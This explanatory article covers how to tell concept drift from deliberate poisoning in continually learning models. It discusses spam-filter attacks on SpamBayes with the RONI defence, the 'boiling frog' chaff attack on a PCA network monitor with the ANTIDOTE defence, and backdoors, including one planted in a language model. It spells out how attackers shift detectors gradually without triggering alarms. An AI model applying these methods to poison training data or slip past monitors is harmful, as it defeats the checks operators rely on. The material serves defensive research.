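# Telling drift from poisoning in models that keep learning, and quarantining suspect updates

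## Why a learning model's change has two possible causes

Most machine-learning models stop learning before anyone uses them. Engineers train a model on a collection of examples, fix its parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds to an input) and release it. *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025), a paper on large general-purpose models, compares such a model to a snapshot of the world at the time of training. A continually learning model, by contrast, keeps adjusting its parameters in response to new data after release. Spam filters and malware scanners work this way because spam and malware keep changing. Each change to the parameters is an update, which may come from a batch of new examples, a new task or one participant in a shared training scheme.

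Research on continual learning has mostly focused on forgetting. New training tends to overwrite what a model learned earlier, and a common remedy is to keep a small store of old examples and mix them into later training. Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, point out that this remedy assumes the old examples stay true. If the world has changed, replaying them pulls the model back towards outdated patterns. The model therefore has to revise what it learned as well as retain it, and a model that revises itself on incoming data is open to manipulation by anyone who can supply some of that data.

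NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, gives an example in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning. Engineers often retrain the systems that monitor industrial plants for cyberattacks, because a plant's normal readings drift over time. An attacker can feed in signals that imitate a corrupted sensor during retraining, and the retrained system then misses the real attack.

### Drift

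Drift is a change over time in the distribution of the data, without any intent to corrupt the model. The distribution here means how often each kind of input turns up, and with which correct label. Write x for an input and y for its label. In input drift the frequencies p(x) change while the rule p(y | x), which gives the chance of each label for a given input, stays as it was. In concept drift the rule itself changes, so that the same input now deserves a different label. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, illustrate the first with a weather model that learned from autumn data and then receives winter data, and the second with a diagnostic model whose symptoms come to indicate a different illness once a new strain circulates. (They call these virtual and real drift, and use "concept drift" for both, as many authors do.)

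Input drift can do damage too. Ashrafee and colleagues imagine a model that has learned to separate kittens from adult dogs. The kittens grow up, and puppies replace the dogs. The correct label for any given picture has not changed, but the boundary the model learned no longer separates the two classes correctly.

Drift also varies in pace. Sudden drift replaces the old distribution at once, as the COVID-19 pandemic did with consumer behaviour. In gradual drift, the old and new distributions alternate for a while, and the new one becomes more frequent. Incremental drift passes through intermediate states, as when a climate warms. Recurring drift brings back an earlier distribution, such as holiday spending each December.

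As an example of incremental drift, Khan and Sadaoui describe fraudsters who move from stolen cards to virtual cards and bots. Although these fraudsters are adversaries, their change of habit counts as drift as long as they only want to get past the model. A spammer who rewords a message to get past a filter causes drift, but if he sends the same message so that the filter learns the wrong lesson from it, he is poisoning the filter. The difference is his purpose, which isn't recorded in the message.

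### Poisoning

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data or updates to change what a model learns. NIST classifies these attacks by the attacker's goal. An availability attack lowers the model's overall accuracy until it is useless. The crudest method is label flipping, in which the attacker submits examples with wrong labels, but the attacker may need to mislabel a large share of the data for it to work.

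A targeted attack changes the model's answers on a few chosen inputs. NIST reports one on VirusTotal, a service that collects and classifies suspicious files. Someone uploaded many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family, and the service began to misclassify that family. Attackers do not always need to control the labels. Researchers have built "clean-label" attacks for malware platforms, where attackers submit the files but antivirus tools label them.

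A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the first published demonstration, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images as a class they chose. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class.

Availability attacks and harmful drift both lower average accuracy. Targeted attacks and backdoors can leave it almost unchanged, so an operator who watches only the average may miss them.

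### The same data from two causes

Suppose a spam filter learns each day from 1,000 messages that users have labelled. One day, 30 of them contain the phrase "confirm your delivery slot" and are labelled "harmless", though the phrase had previously appeared only in spam. Perhaps a supermarket has started a delivery service and its customers are moving its messages out of the junk folder. Or perhaps a spammer has opened some accounts, sent the phrase to them and marked it as safe, so that next week's campaign will get through. NIST reports that attackers tried something similar around 2016, sending millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam classifier.

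Let P be the distribution of labelled messages before the change, Q the distribution of the new ones, and a the fraction that comes from Q. The filter's training data then follow the mixture

(1 − a)P + aQ

with a = 0.03. Statisticians know this expression as Huber's contamination model, after Peter Huber's work of 1964. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, notes that the causes of contamination run from innocent errors to data poisoning, and the formula has no term for the cause. Writers on drift arrived at the same expression from the other side. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, describe a stream in the middle of incremental drift as (1 − α)D₀ + αD₁, where D₀ is the old distribution, D₁ the new one, and α climbs from 0 to 1 over the transition. On that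 description a filter at 3% could be three days into an honest change that will take a hundred.

Now take any test that uses only the data. If the supermarket's customers and the spammer produce the same Q, the 1,000 messages have the same distribution in both cases, and therefore so does the test's result:

Pr(alarm | attack) = Pr(alarm | real change)

A test that catches 90% of such attacks also flags 90% of such real changes. An operator who thought an attack was one-twentieth as likely as a real change before the test should still think so afterward. More data of the same kind will not help, because a million messages from the mixture are as ambiguous as a thousand.

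The argument assumes that the attacker can produce the same Q that an honest change would have produced. Many attackers do not manage this. If the 30 messages had consisted of random words, nobody would think they came from a supermarket. But that judgment depends on knowing what honest messages look like, and that knowledge did not come from the day's 1,000 messages. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) similarly showed that, without assumptions about how the training data are structured, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. Their own detection method assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) have since proved a formal limit for one family of continual-learning methods.

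Huber's formula assumes that the attacker chooses the contaminating distribution Q in advance, without seeing the honest data. For attackers who only add data, this assumption is less restrictive than it appears. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) proves that an algorithm that copes with such an attacker can be converted into one that copes with an attacker who sees the honest data first, using modestly more data and computing time.

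An operator could use tools from robust statistics to limit how much any small group of examples can change the model, without determining the cause of the change. Kamath's simplest case is the median. If n readings come from a bell curve with a spread of 1 and an adversary replaces a fraction a of them, the median will with high probability stay within a constant multiple of 1/√n + a of the true centre. A single extreme reading, by contrast, can move the ordinary average arbitrarily far. This is valuable protection against the spammer, but it equally limits the influence of the supermarket's customers, who are also 3% of the data and whose messages the filter ought to learn from.

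Timing looks like a more promising way to tell drift from poisoning. Korycki and Krawczyk expect real drift to take up more and more of the stream, while attacks come in bursts and stay a small fraction of it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance written with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other partner agencies, advises that slow, gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack. This rule of thumb is a reasonable first guess, but it fails when drift is sudden or a patient attacker starts small. Waiting also has a drawback at the start of a real change, when, as *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) warned, the first examples from a new source are easy to mistake for random noise.

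### Information from outside the stream

To break the tie an operator needs some observation that would come out differently in the two cases. Five kinds recur in practice.

The first is provenance, the record of where each example came from and what happened to it on the way. If the 30 labels came from accounts that all opened last Tuesday, the supermarket explanation looks weak. The 2025 guidance recommends a signed, append-only log of every change to the data, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. Knowing where data came from doesn't establish that it is honest, and even the origin can mislead. Some large image collections are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired domain on the list controls what later downloads fetch from it. The guidance puts the cost of an effective attack of this kind as low as 60 dollars for one collection. Checking downloads against a stored fingerprint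 of the original file exposes the swap, but this helps less with a source that is supposed to change, such as a news page.

Trusted reference data are a small set of examples that the operator has good reason to believe are clean. The operator trains a copy of the model on the suspect data and checks whether it does worse on the reference set. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) reports that a practical test for poison is possible with some clean data, but leaves open how much the test needs. After concept drift, the old reference labels are wrong, so a correct update will fail the test. Someone then has to refresh the set and decide which new data to trust.

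Labels that arrive later often show whether a change was drift or poisoning. For example, the operator can tell once recipients of the delivery messages complain the following week or turn up at the supermarket to collect their shopping. The drawbacks are the delay and the cost of having labels checked. Korycki and Krawczyk describe how an attacker can exploit that cost by injecting examples that look novel enough to send to an expert. Even if the expert identifies every one as fake, checking them uses up the budget.

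Requiring agreement between independent sources makes poisoning harder. The agencies suggest, for instance, trusting a pairing of image and caption only when it appears on many different websites, since an attacker would then have to corrupt many of them. However, thirty accounts may not belong to thirty different people, and something truly new may have only one source on its first day.

Older checkpoints are earlier saved copies of the model. The operator can run the same messages through last month's copy and today's to find out what has changed in the model's behaviour and roughly when. The date is of little use without the provenance log, which lets the operator narrow the search to the data that arrived just before the change.

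### Quarantine

Quarantine means holding data or an update back from the deployed model until somebody, or some test, has examined it. For the spam filter it would go like this:

1. The operator stores the 30 messages apart from the training data, with their source and time of arrival. The filter goes on working with its existing parameters.
2. The operator trains a separate copy of the filter with the held messages included, compares it with the deployed filter on trusted reference data, and checks the accounts behind the labels.
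3. If the evidence points clearly one way, the operator admits the messages or rejects them. If it is mixed, a person looks at them.
4. Before any admitted update goes live, the operator saves a checkpoint and logs which data went into the update.

Systems that adapt to drift already have much of the machinery for quarantine. A drift detector signals when new data differ enough from old data to call for adaptation, and many detectors give two signals. The first is a warning, which prompts the system to start collecting recent examples in a buffer and train a replacement model in the background. The second prompts it to swap in the replacement. Quarantine adds an examination between the two signals, and this examination has to test more than whether the data have changed. In 2020 Korycki and Krawczyk criticised the leading detectors for measuring only how different the new data were.

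There is a good case for keeping suspicious data in isolation when a model learns continually, although the joint guidance advises organisations that acquire datasets not to store such data at all. Investigators may need the data to trace an attack, and the operator will want to train on it if the change turns out to be real.

### Two errors and a base rate

Quarantine can fail by admitting poison or by refusing a real change. If it refuses a real change, the model becomes outdated. The supermarket's messages keep landing in the junk folder, and every later change that builds on this one makes the filter a little worse. Korycki and Krawczyk warn that a learner which treats every new distribution as corrupt cannot adapt. An attacker may even prefer this second failure. He can slow or cancel the model's adaptation by injecting contrary examples during a real change.

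How often each error occurs depends heavily on how common poisoning is. Suppose that of 1,000 updates 10 are poisoned, 200 carry real drift and 790 are ordinary, and that a detector flags 90% of the poisoned updates, 90% of those with drift and 2% of the ordinary ones. (The figures are invented, and 90% would be generous for a well-hidden backdoor.)

| Kind of update | Number | Expected flags | Share of all flags |
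|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 10 | 9 | 4.4% |
| Real drift | 200 | 180 | 87.9% |
| Ordinary | 790 | 15.8 | 7.7% |
| Total | 1,000 | 204.8 | 100% |

About 205 updates are flagged, and about 4% of those are poisoned. An operator who rejects them all stops nine attacks but also loses 180 real changes. Leaving aside the ordinary updates, this is worthwhile only if one poisoned update does more than 20 times as much harm as rejecting one real change. That may well be true for a malware scanner, but it seems unlikely for a film recommender. Having a person review all 205 would take about 34 hours at ten minutes each.

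A more accurate detector of the same type would barely help. If it never flagged an ordinary update, the poisoned share of flagged updates would rise from 4.4% to 4.8%. The flagged updates still include 20 with real drift for each poisoned one, the same ratio as before the detector ran, which follows from the mixture argument.

A second check that uses outside information does raise the share of flagged updates that are poisoned. Suppose the operator checks the sources of the 205 flagged updates, and this check marks as suspect eight of the nine poisoned ones and, wrongly, one in ten of the rest. A person then has about 28 updates to read, of which 29% are poisoned. Two poisoned updates still get in, one because it passed the source check and the other because it was never flagged.

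### When quarantine fails

There are two ways to repair a poisoned model. Rollback replaces the current model with an earlier checkpoint. It is quick, and it works if the checkpoint predates the attack, but the model also loses every legitimate change it has learned since. If the attack went unnoticed for a year, that means losing at least a year of learning. Machine unlearning aims to be more selective, changing the trained model so that it behaves as if chosen training data, called the forget set, had never been used. The remaining training data are the retain set. Deleting the 30 messages from the database does not achieve this, because their effect is already in the parameters. The sure method is to retrain from scratch on the retain set, but that may cost too much for a large model, so unlearning algorithms try to get close to the same result at lower cost. They need a forget set, so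 somebody first has to work out which examples were poisoned. NIST describes "poison forensics", a technique that traces an attack detected in use back to the training examples responsible.

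## A spam filter that tests each message before learning from it

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues poisoned SpamBayes, a free filter downloaded more than 700,000 times. They also proposed a defence that tests each message against trusted mail before the filter learns from it. Nelson tested both the attacks and the defence more thoroughly in his 2010 doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*.

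### How SpamBayes scores a word

SpamBayes labels each message as spam, legitimate or unsure, according to the words in it. Let S and H be the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and S(w) and H(w) the numbers of each that contain the word w. The raw score of the word is

P(w) = H·S(w) / (H·S(w) + S·H(w))

This is 0 for a word that has appeared only in legitimate mail and 1 for a word that has appeared only in spam. A word seen once would therefore get an extreme score, so the filter pulls every score towards 0.5. If n training messages contain the word, its final score under the default settings is

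f(w) = (0.5 + n·P(w)) / (1 + n)

To classify a new message, SpamBayes combines the scores of up to 150 of the message's most telling words into one number between 0 and 1. It labels the message legitimate if that number is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and unsure otherwise.

Suppose the training set holds 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the word "tender" appears in ten legitimate messages and no spam. Its score is 0.05. Someone then sends 100 spam messages containing "tender", and after the next training its score is 0.90. If those messages also contained a common word such as "meeting", which was already in 2,000 legitimate messages and 200 spam messages, its score would rise only from 0.09 to 0.13. The scores of rare words are easier to shift, and these words include the names of people, firms and products that distinguish a particular message.

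The sender can do this because the filter has to keep learning as spam and legitimate mail change. *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift* (Fernando and Komninos, 2026) is a recent study of the resulting loss of accuracy in phishing filters. Nelson and colleagues assume that an organisation keeps up by retraining SpamBayes about once a week on all the mail it has received, so anyone who can email the organisation can add to its training data. Careful labelling doesn't help, because the attack messages are unsolicited junk and "spam" is the correct label for them.

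### Two attacks on legitimate mail

In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends messages containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. Once the filter learns these messages as spam, the words count against any legitimate message that uses them. The attacker hopes the user will lose so much mail that he turns the filter off. Nelson tested the attack on a public collection based on the email of the energy company Enron, with 10,000 training messages, half of them spam. He added 101 attack messages, about 1% of the total.

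| Words in each attack message | Legitimate mail misclassified |
|---|---|
| Every possible word (simulated) | 96% |
| 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups | 37% |
| 25,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups | 19% |
| 98,568 words of an English dictionary | 18% |

The Usenet lists are more effective for their size because they include the slang and misspellings that people use in email. The 1% figure is a little misleading because the attack messages are enormous. At 2% of the messages, the English-dictionary attack contained seven times as many words as all the original mail. A limit on message size would stop the crudest version, but Nelson points out that the attacker could split the dictionary across more, shorter messages.

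A focused attack targets one expected message. A firm bidding for a contract might send the customer spam that mentions a rival's name, products and staff, to keep the customer from seeing the rival's bid. With 101 attack messages among 10,000, an attacker who knew half the words of the target message got it classified as spam or unsure more than 90% of the time. The security company Kaspersky describes a similar scenario for its own mail-quarantine model on its research site, Securelist, in which the attacker imitates the technical headers of the rival's mail and adds obvious spam content underneath.

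Both attacks rely on messages that users correctly label as spam. If a spammer can fool users into accepting some messages as legitimate, he can also get his own later mail past the filter. Nelson built messages with a spammer's headers and harmless text in the body. When these made up 1% of the training set and were labelled legitimate, SpamBayes failed to recognise more than 80% of the spammer's later mail, compared with about 10% before.

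Nelson suspected that some of this was already happening. He reprints four messages that his colleagues received between 2006 and 2010. They are strings of words that advertise nothing, and one has the subject line "commodious delouse corpsman". He saw too few such messages to poison a large commercial filter.

### Reject On Negative Impact

The defence, Reject On Negative Impact or RONI, measures how much harm each candidate message does. In Nelson's 2010 version it goes as follows:

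1. The operator starts with about 1,000 messages that he believes are clean and correctly labelled. He sets 50 aside for calibration. From the rest he draws three pairs of samples, each pair consisting of 100 training messages and 100 quiz messages.
2. For each pair he trains one filter on the 100 training messages, and another on the same messages plus the candidate.
3. Both filters classify the quiz messages. He notes how many more or fewer legitimate messages the second filter gets right, does the same for spam, and averages each change over the three pairs.
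4. He puts the 50 calibration messages through the same procedure to see how much an ordinary message changes the results. The threshold is three standard deviations below the median change.
5. If the candidate's average change for either kind of mail falls below the threshold, he rejects the candidate.

The small training samples make the effect of a single message visible, because one message can shift many word scores in a sample of 100 but would barely change them in a sample of 10,000.

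In an invented example, each quiz sample has 50 legitimate and 50 spam messages. For legitimate mail, the calibration messages have a median change of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.2, so the threshold is −3.6. Adding a dictionary message labelled as spam cuts the number of legitimate messages classified correctly from 47 to 35 in the first trial, from 48 to 39 in the second and from 46 to 37 in the third. The average change is −10, which is below the threshold, so the operator rejects the message. An everyday spam message causes changes of −1, 0 and −2, which average −1, so the operator accepts it.

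Nelson and colleagues first tried RONI in 2008 with even smaller samples, 20 training and 50 quiz messages drawn five times. Every dictionary message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while none of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4, so any threshold between those values separated the two groups perfectly. Soon afterwards, Justin Mason suggested on the SpamBayes mailing list that the scheme might be worth building. Van Gasse (2008) replied in *interesting paper* that he already did something like it by intuition when training his filter by hand.

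In the larger test, RONI again rejected every dictionary message, but it also rejected about 3% of ordinary mail. When the English-dictionary attack made up 1% of the training mail, RONI raised the share of legitimate messages classified correctly from 66% back to 95%. At these rejection rates, an inbox of 1,000 messages that included ten attacks would yield about 39 rejections, only a quarter of them attacks. The extra rejections do a spam filter little harm. With no attack under way, RONI lowered accuracy on legitimate mail from about 97% to 95% and raised it on spam from 80% to 87%, perhaps because training on some ordinary messages makes the filter less accurate.

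Testing each candidate requires training three extra filters, so 1,000 candidates require 3,000 training runs. That is feasible when training consists of counting words, but usually not for large neural networks. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) also criticises RONI for using samples inefficiently.

### Harm that the quiz does not cover

RONI mostly fails against the focused attack, which aims to make the filter misclassify one future message. The mail RONI uses for testing may contain nothing like that message. RONI removed 7% of the attack messages when the attacker knew 10% of the target's words. This rose to 25% when the attacker knew all of them, because longer word lists overlap more with other mail. Even then, only 21% of the target messages were classified as legitimate.

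The operator could include the attacker's likely target in the mail used to test the filter. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) examines targeted RONI, which measures a candidate message's effect on the target alone. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) objects that the defender then has to know what the attacker is targeting. The defender can sometimes guess. A company inviting bids could include last year's bids in its test mail, but it cannot do this for every message that somebody might want to suppress.

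Knowing the target of an attack can help a reviewer find poisoned examples. The more recent *f-INE* (2025) ranks training examples by their influence on a chosen set of test questions. In one experiment, poisoned instructions had taught a language model to write more negatively about Joe Biden. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 60% of those instructions, compared with 44% for an earlier method and 20% for a random order. A reviewer who knew which subject to test and read that fifth would still miss more than a third of the poisoned instructions.

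Because both versions of RONI test messages one at a time, they may also miss examples that do little harm individually but mislead the model together, as *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) warns. Splitting a dictionary into many short messages should also help an attacker, since each message would do less damage.

### An honest message can fail the test

RONI can reject correctly labelled messages when legitimate mail drifts, as the supermarket's delivery messages show. Until now the phrase "confirm your delivery slot" has appeared only in spam, and the operator's quiz mail includes some of that spam. A customer labels a genuine delivery message as legitimate. Training on it lowers the scores of the words in the phrase, so some of the old spam in the quiz slips through. Suppose the number of spam messages classified correctly falls from 44 to 39, from 43 to 39 and from 45 to 40, an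 average change of −4.7. If the threshold for spam is also −3.6, the operator rejects the message even though it is genuine and correctly labelled.

The same message from a spammer would also score −4.7. RONI correctly measured how much the message hurt the filter's performance on old mail, but the operator wants to know how it would affect performance on next week's mail. As long as he tests each delivery message against the same set of old mail, the hundredth will fail just as the first did.

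Nelson had warned that RONI may slow the filter's learning, because a new type of spam, correctly labelled, can look more like the old legitimate mail than like the old spam. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) reports a related failure in models that several participants train together, where a central server used RONI to test each update on trusted data. The test set was an even mix of handwritten digits, and RONI wrongly flagged updates from participants whose own data had a different mix.

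### Refreshing the trusted mail

If the operator adds a few recent delivery messages to the quiz, labelled as legitimate, a filter trained on the candidate gets more of them right, and this gain can offset the losses on old spam. Removing old spam that no longer circulates shrinks those losses, and the filter can then learn from the supermarket's messages.

If the operator takes the new labels from the same user reports that feed the filter, the spammer's accounts can supply quiz messages as well as training messages. RONI would then tend to accept the spammer's poison, and could reject an honest report that the spammer's messages are spam. The operator therefore needs labels from people with no connection to the suspect accounts. For instance, the operator could pay staff to check a random sample of mail that is a few weeks old, so that complaints have had time to arrive. This costs money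 and leaves the reference set a few weeks out of date.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) notes that a defender with plenty of trusted data could train on that data alone. For email, this would work only with a constant supply of newly checked messages, because spam changes and last year's trusted mail doesn't include the newer kinds.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) offers some evidence from image classifiers on how clean a refreshed set has to be. It uses a detector that compares suspect images with a trusted set to find those carrying a backdoor trigger, and measures how likely the detector is to rank a randomly chosen poisoned image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. When 5% of the trusted set carried the same trigger, this probability fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for one variant of the detector and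 from 0.997 to 0.878 for another. Contaminating 1% of the set with a different trigger made no difference to either. So a few stray errors may be tolerable, but an attacker who can place his own kind of poison in the trusted set gains a real advantage. The result does not carry over directly to RONI, which tests training messages by their effect on accuracy.

Newer methods need less computation than RONI but still depend on old examples. *SAGE* (2026) compares each training image with a set of verified clean and verified poisoned images, using a similarity measure learned beforehand. It estimates the probability that the image is poisoned as the similarity-weighted share of poisoned images in that set, and removes the image if the estimate reaches 0.5. This needs no retraining for each candidate, but a clean image of a new kind is still scored by its resemblance to older ones. *Addressing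 The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) tests a whole task at a time. The system saves a checkpoint, trains on the new task, and measures how the model's internal representation has shifted from layer to layer. If the shift grows faster than it did for one clean task at the start, the system rolls back and skips the new task. It would also skip a clean task that changes the model more sharply than that first one did.

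### Attempts to skew Gmail's filter

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), a first-hand account from Google's anti-abuse work, reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The post gives neither the number of false reports nor the outcome of the attempts.

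Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply. This limit works without knowing which reports are honest, but it gives spammers a reason to acquire more accounts, and he describes a busy black market in them. He also recommends a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content that every new classifier must label correctly before launch. This test applies RONI's idea to a whole retrained model, so it can catch harm that many messages do together. However, it doesn't identify the messages responsible, and the dataset needs refreshing like any other reference set.

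Finally, he suggests running the new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic to see how much has changed. A large difference gives the operator a reason to hold the update back and investigate. But an attacker who spreads the attack over many retrainings can keep each difference small.

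## A network monitor misled by slow changes

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested an attack spread gradually over several retrainings of a program that watches a computer network for floods of traffic. The program learns from unlabeled traffic measurements, so the attacker only has to send data across the network and doesn't need to mislabel anything or fool a user.

### How the monitor learns what is normal

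The measurements came from Abilene, a backbone network that connected American universities, and covered about six months of 2004. Traffic entered and left the network at 12 hubs. The traffic from one hub to another forms a flow, and there were 144 flows, counting traffic that enters and leaves at the same hub. The monitor records only the total volume on each of 54 links, not the individual flows. It takes a reading every five minutes, which gives 2,016 readings a week, each a list of 54 numbers.

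Lakhina, Crovella and Diot published the detection method in 2004. It works because traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, for example between day and night. Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the direction in which the readings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary next most, and so on. On Abilene the first four directions captured most of the variation. The monitor learns these four from one week of readings. In the following week it splits each new reading into a part that lies along the four directions and a remainder, and raises an alarm if the squared size of the remainder exceeds a threshold.

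Suppose a network has only two links, A and B, which each carry 50 units on average and always rise and fall together by the same amount. The monitor learns the single direction (1, 1). A flood then adds 30 units to B alone, so the reading differs from the average by (0, 30). The learned direction accounts for (15, 15) of this and leaves a remainder of (−15, 15), whose squared size is 450. This exceeds the monitor's threshold of 200, so it raises an alarm.

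Suppose an attacker had added traffic to B whenever it was busy during the training week, so that B varied twice as much as A. The learned direction becomes (1, 2). It accounts for (12, 24) of the same flood and leaves (−12, 6), whose squared size of 180 is too small to trigger an alarm.

The attacker gets this opportunity because traffic drifts, so operators have to retrain the monitor. Rubinstein and colleagues assume that operators retrain it every week on the previous week's readings, leaving out any that the monitor flagged.

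### One week of extra traffic

The attacker in the study plans a denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with more traffic than it can handle, and he wants the flood to cross the network without setting off an alarm. He has taken over some machines or a router at the hub where the flood will enter. During the training week, he sends extra traffic, called chaff, along the route the flood will take.

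The least informed attacker adds a fixed amount of chaff at random times. A better informed one can see the traffic on the entry link, and adds chaff only when that traffic is above average. The amount is

c = (y − α)^θ

where y is the current volume, α is usually the average volume, and θ sets the strength of the attack. The chaff therefore peaks when honest traffic peaks, as in the two-link example. A third attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic. The researchers included him as a worst case, since nobody is likely to have that knowledge.

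They then simulated a flood on each of the 144 flows in each five-minute interval of the following week. Without chaff, the monitor missed 3.67% of the floods. When chaff raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28% for the attacker who could see only his entry link and 38% for the one who knew everything. The attacker needed about 18% more traffic to get half of the floods through. With 20% more, the monitor did little better than guessing. Learning more than four directions doesn't help, according to an earlier report on the same work, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008).

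### The boiling frog attack

A jump of 18% in one week might attract attention, so the researchers also designed a slower version. They named it the boiling frog attack, after the folk tale that a frog will sit in water until it boils if the temperature rises slowly enough. (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues (2012), in *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, gave nearly the same name to an attack on network coordinate systems, which estimate the delay between computers.) It works like this:

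1. In the first week the attacker adds a small amount of chaff. The monitor, trained on clean readings, flags little of it.
2. At the end of the week the operator drops the flagged readings and retrains the monitor on the rest, which include most of the chaff.
3. In the second week the attacker adds more. The new model already treats last week's level as normal, so the monitor accepts most of the increase as well.
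4. He continues until the model has tilted far enough, then stops sending chaff and launches the flood.

The monitor starts from scratch at each retraining and keeps no old readings. The poison still carries over, because last week's model filters this week's readings before the next model trains on them.

The researchers tried schedules that raised average traffic on the target links by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. Missed detections rose sharply under all four, though the slower schedules took longer. After three weeks, the monitor missed half of the floods under the 5% schedule and more than 70% under the 15% schedule.

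If the target links start at 100 units of traffic, growth of 5% a week takes them to 105, 110 and 116 over three weeks. A campus that fills up at the start of term could produce the same figures. Traffic ends close to the 118 units of the one-week attack (a rough comparison, since the two tests used different data), but it never grows by more than 5% in a week. The slowest schedule, 1% a week, is even harder to question because it adds less than 70% in a year. Growth of 5% a week would multiply traffic more than twelvefold over the same period, and somebody would probably ask why.

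The monitor's filter did little to stop the chaff. Under the three slower schedules, it rejected about 5% of the chaff each week. Under the fastest, it rejected more at first, but after about a month the accepted chaff had changed the model so much that the rejection rate fell to the same level.

These multi-week results all come from simulated traffic. The real Abilene measurements changed so much that the PCA monitor worked inconsistently from week to week, so the researchers generated traffic with daily and weekly cycles but no lasting trend. They regarded this as an easy case for the monitor and noted that, with real drift, a learner cannot distinguish harmless change from poisoning. An operator who knew that the simulated traffic had no trend could have recognised steady growth as suspicious, but such growth is a much weaker clue on a real network.

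### A detector that discounts extreme readings

The researchers' defence, called ANTIDOTE, changes how the monitor chooses its directions and how it sets the threshold. PCA measures variation by the standard deviation, which squares each reading's distance from the average and so gives great weight to extreme readings. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation, the median of the distances from the median. The readings 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 have a standard deviation of 1.6 and a median absolute deviation of 1. If an attacker changes the 14 to 100, the standard deviation jumps to 39.6, while the median absolute deviation is still 1. (The researchers multiply it by 1.486, which makes it match the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve.)

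No quick formula gives the direction with the largest median absolute deviation, so ANTIDOTE searches for it with an existing algorithm, PCA-GRID. The algorithm tries many angles between its best direction so far and each axis in turn, narrowing the range of angles as it goes. After finding a direction, it removes the variation along that direction and searches for the next one.

The original threshold assumes that the remainders roughly follow a bell curve, but on Abilene, large remainders were more common than a bell curve predicts. ANTIDOTE instead fits a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values. It uses medians for the fit so that a few poisoned readings cannot move it far. Nelson found that using the new directions with the old threshold would have made the monitor flag too much normal traffic.

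When chaff raised traffic by 10% in a single training week, ANTIDOTE's balance of detections and false alarms worsened only slightly, while the PCA monitor's worsened badly. ANTIDOTE also rejected more of the chaff and protected nearly all of the 144 flows. One exception was traffic that enters and leaves at Washington, which remained moderately exposed under both methods. On clean data the two monitors did about equally well, and Nelson describes the loss from switching to ANTIDOTE as insignificant.

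That loss is encouragingly small, but it was measured in weeks the researchers had chosen because PCA missed the fewest floods in them. A week in which legitimate traffic changes quickly would be a harder test. If a laboratory starts sending large files for an hour each night, the readings from that hour are few and extreme, so ANTIDOTE discounts them just as it discounts chaff. If traffic grows during most of the week, the median absolute deviation grows too, as the operator would want, but an attacker can also raise it by spreading a little chaff over most of the week.

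### How far an attacker can move an average

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how much data an attacker needs to mislead a simpler detector. This detector keeps an average, called the centroid, of the readings it has accepted. It accepts a new reading within a distance r of the centroid and flags any other. The attacker wants it to accept a particular point A outside this radius. He knows the algorithm and the current centroid, and can add readings but not alter existing ones.

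His best move is to send a reading at the very edge of the accepted region, in the direction of A. Suppose the detector began with n readings and keeps everything. The first attack reading then moves the centroid by r/(n + 1), the second by r/(n + 2), and so on, because each new reading is a smaller part of a growing total. Write D for the total displacement, measured in radii. After i attack readings,

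D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

A detector that forgets old data gives every new reading the same weight, 1/n. Each attack reading then moves the centroid by r/n, and

D = i/n

To move the centroid by D radii, the attacker therefore needs at least n(e^D − 1) readings if the detector keeps every reading, but only nD if it discards earlier ones.

Take n = 1,000 and a point A that lies three radii from the centroid. The centroid has to move two radii before the detector will accept A. If every new reading comes from the attacker, he needs about 6,400 readings in the first case and 2,000 in the second. The gap widens quickly with distance:

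| Displacement needed | Detector keeps all data | Detector forgets (n = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | about 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | about 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 5 radii | about 147,000 | 5,000 |

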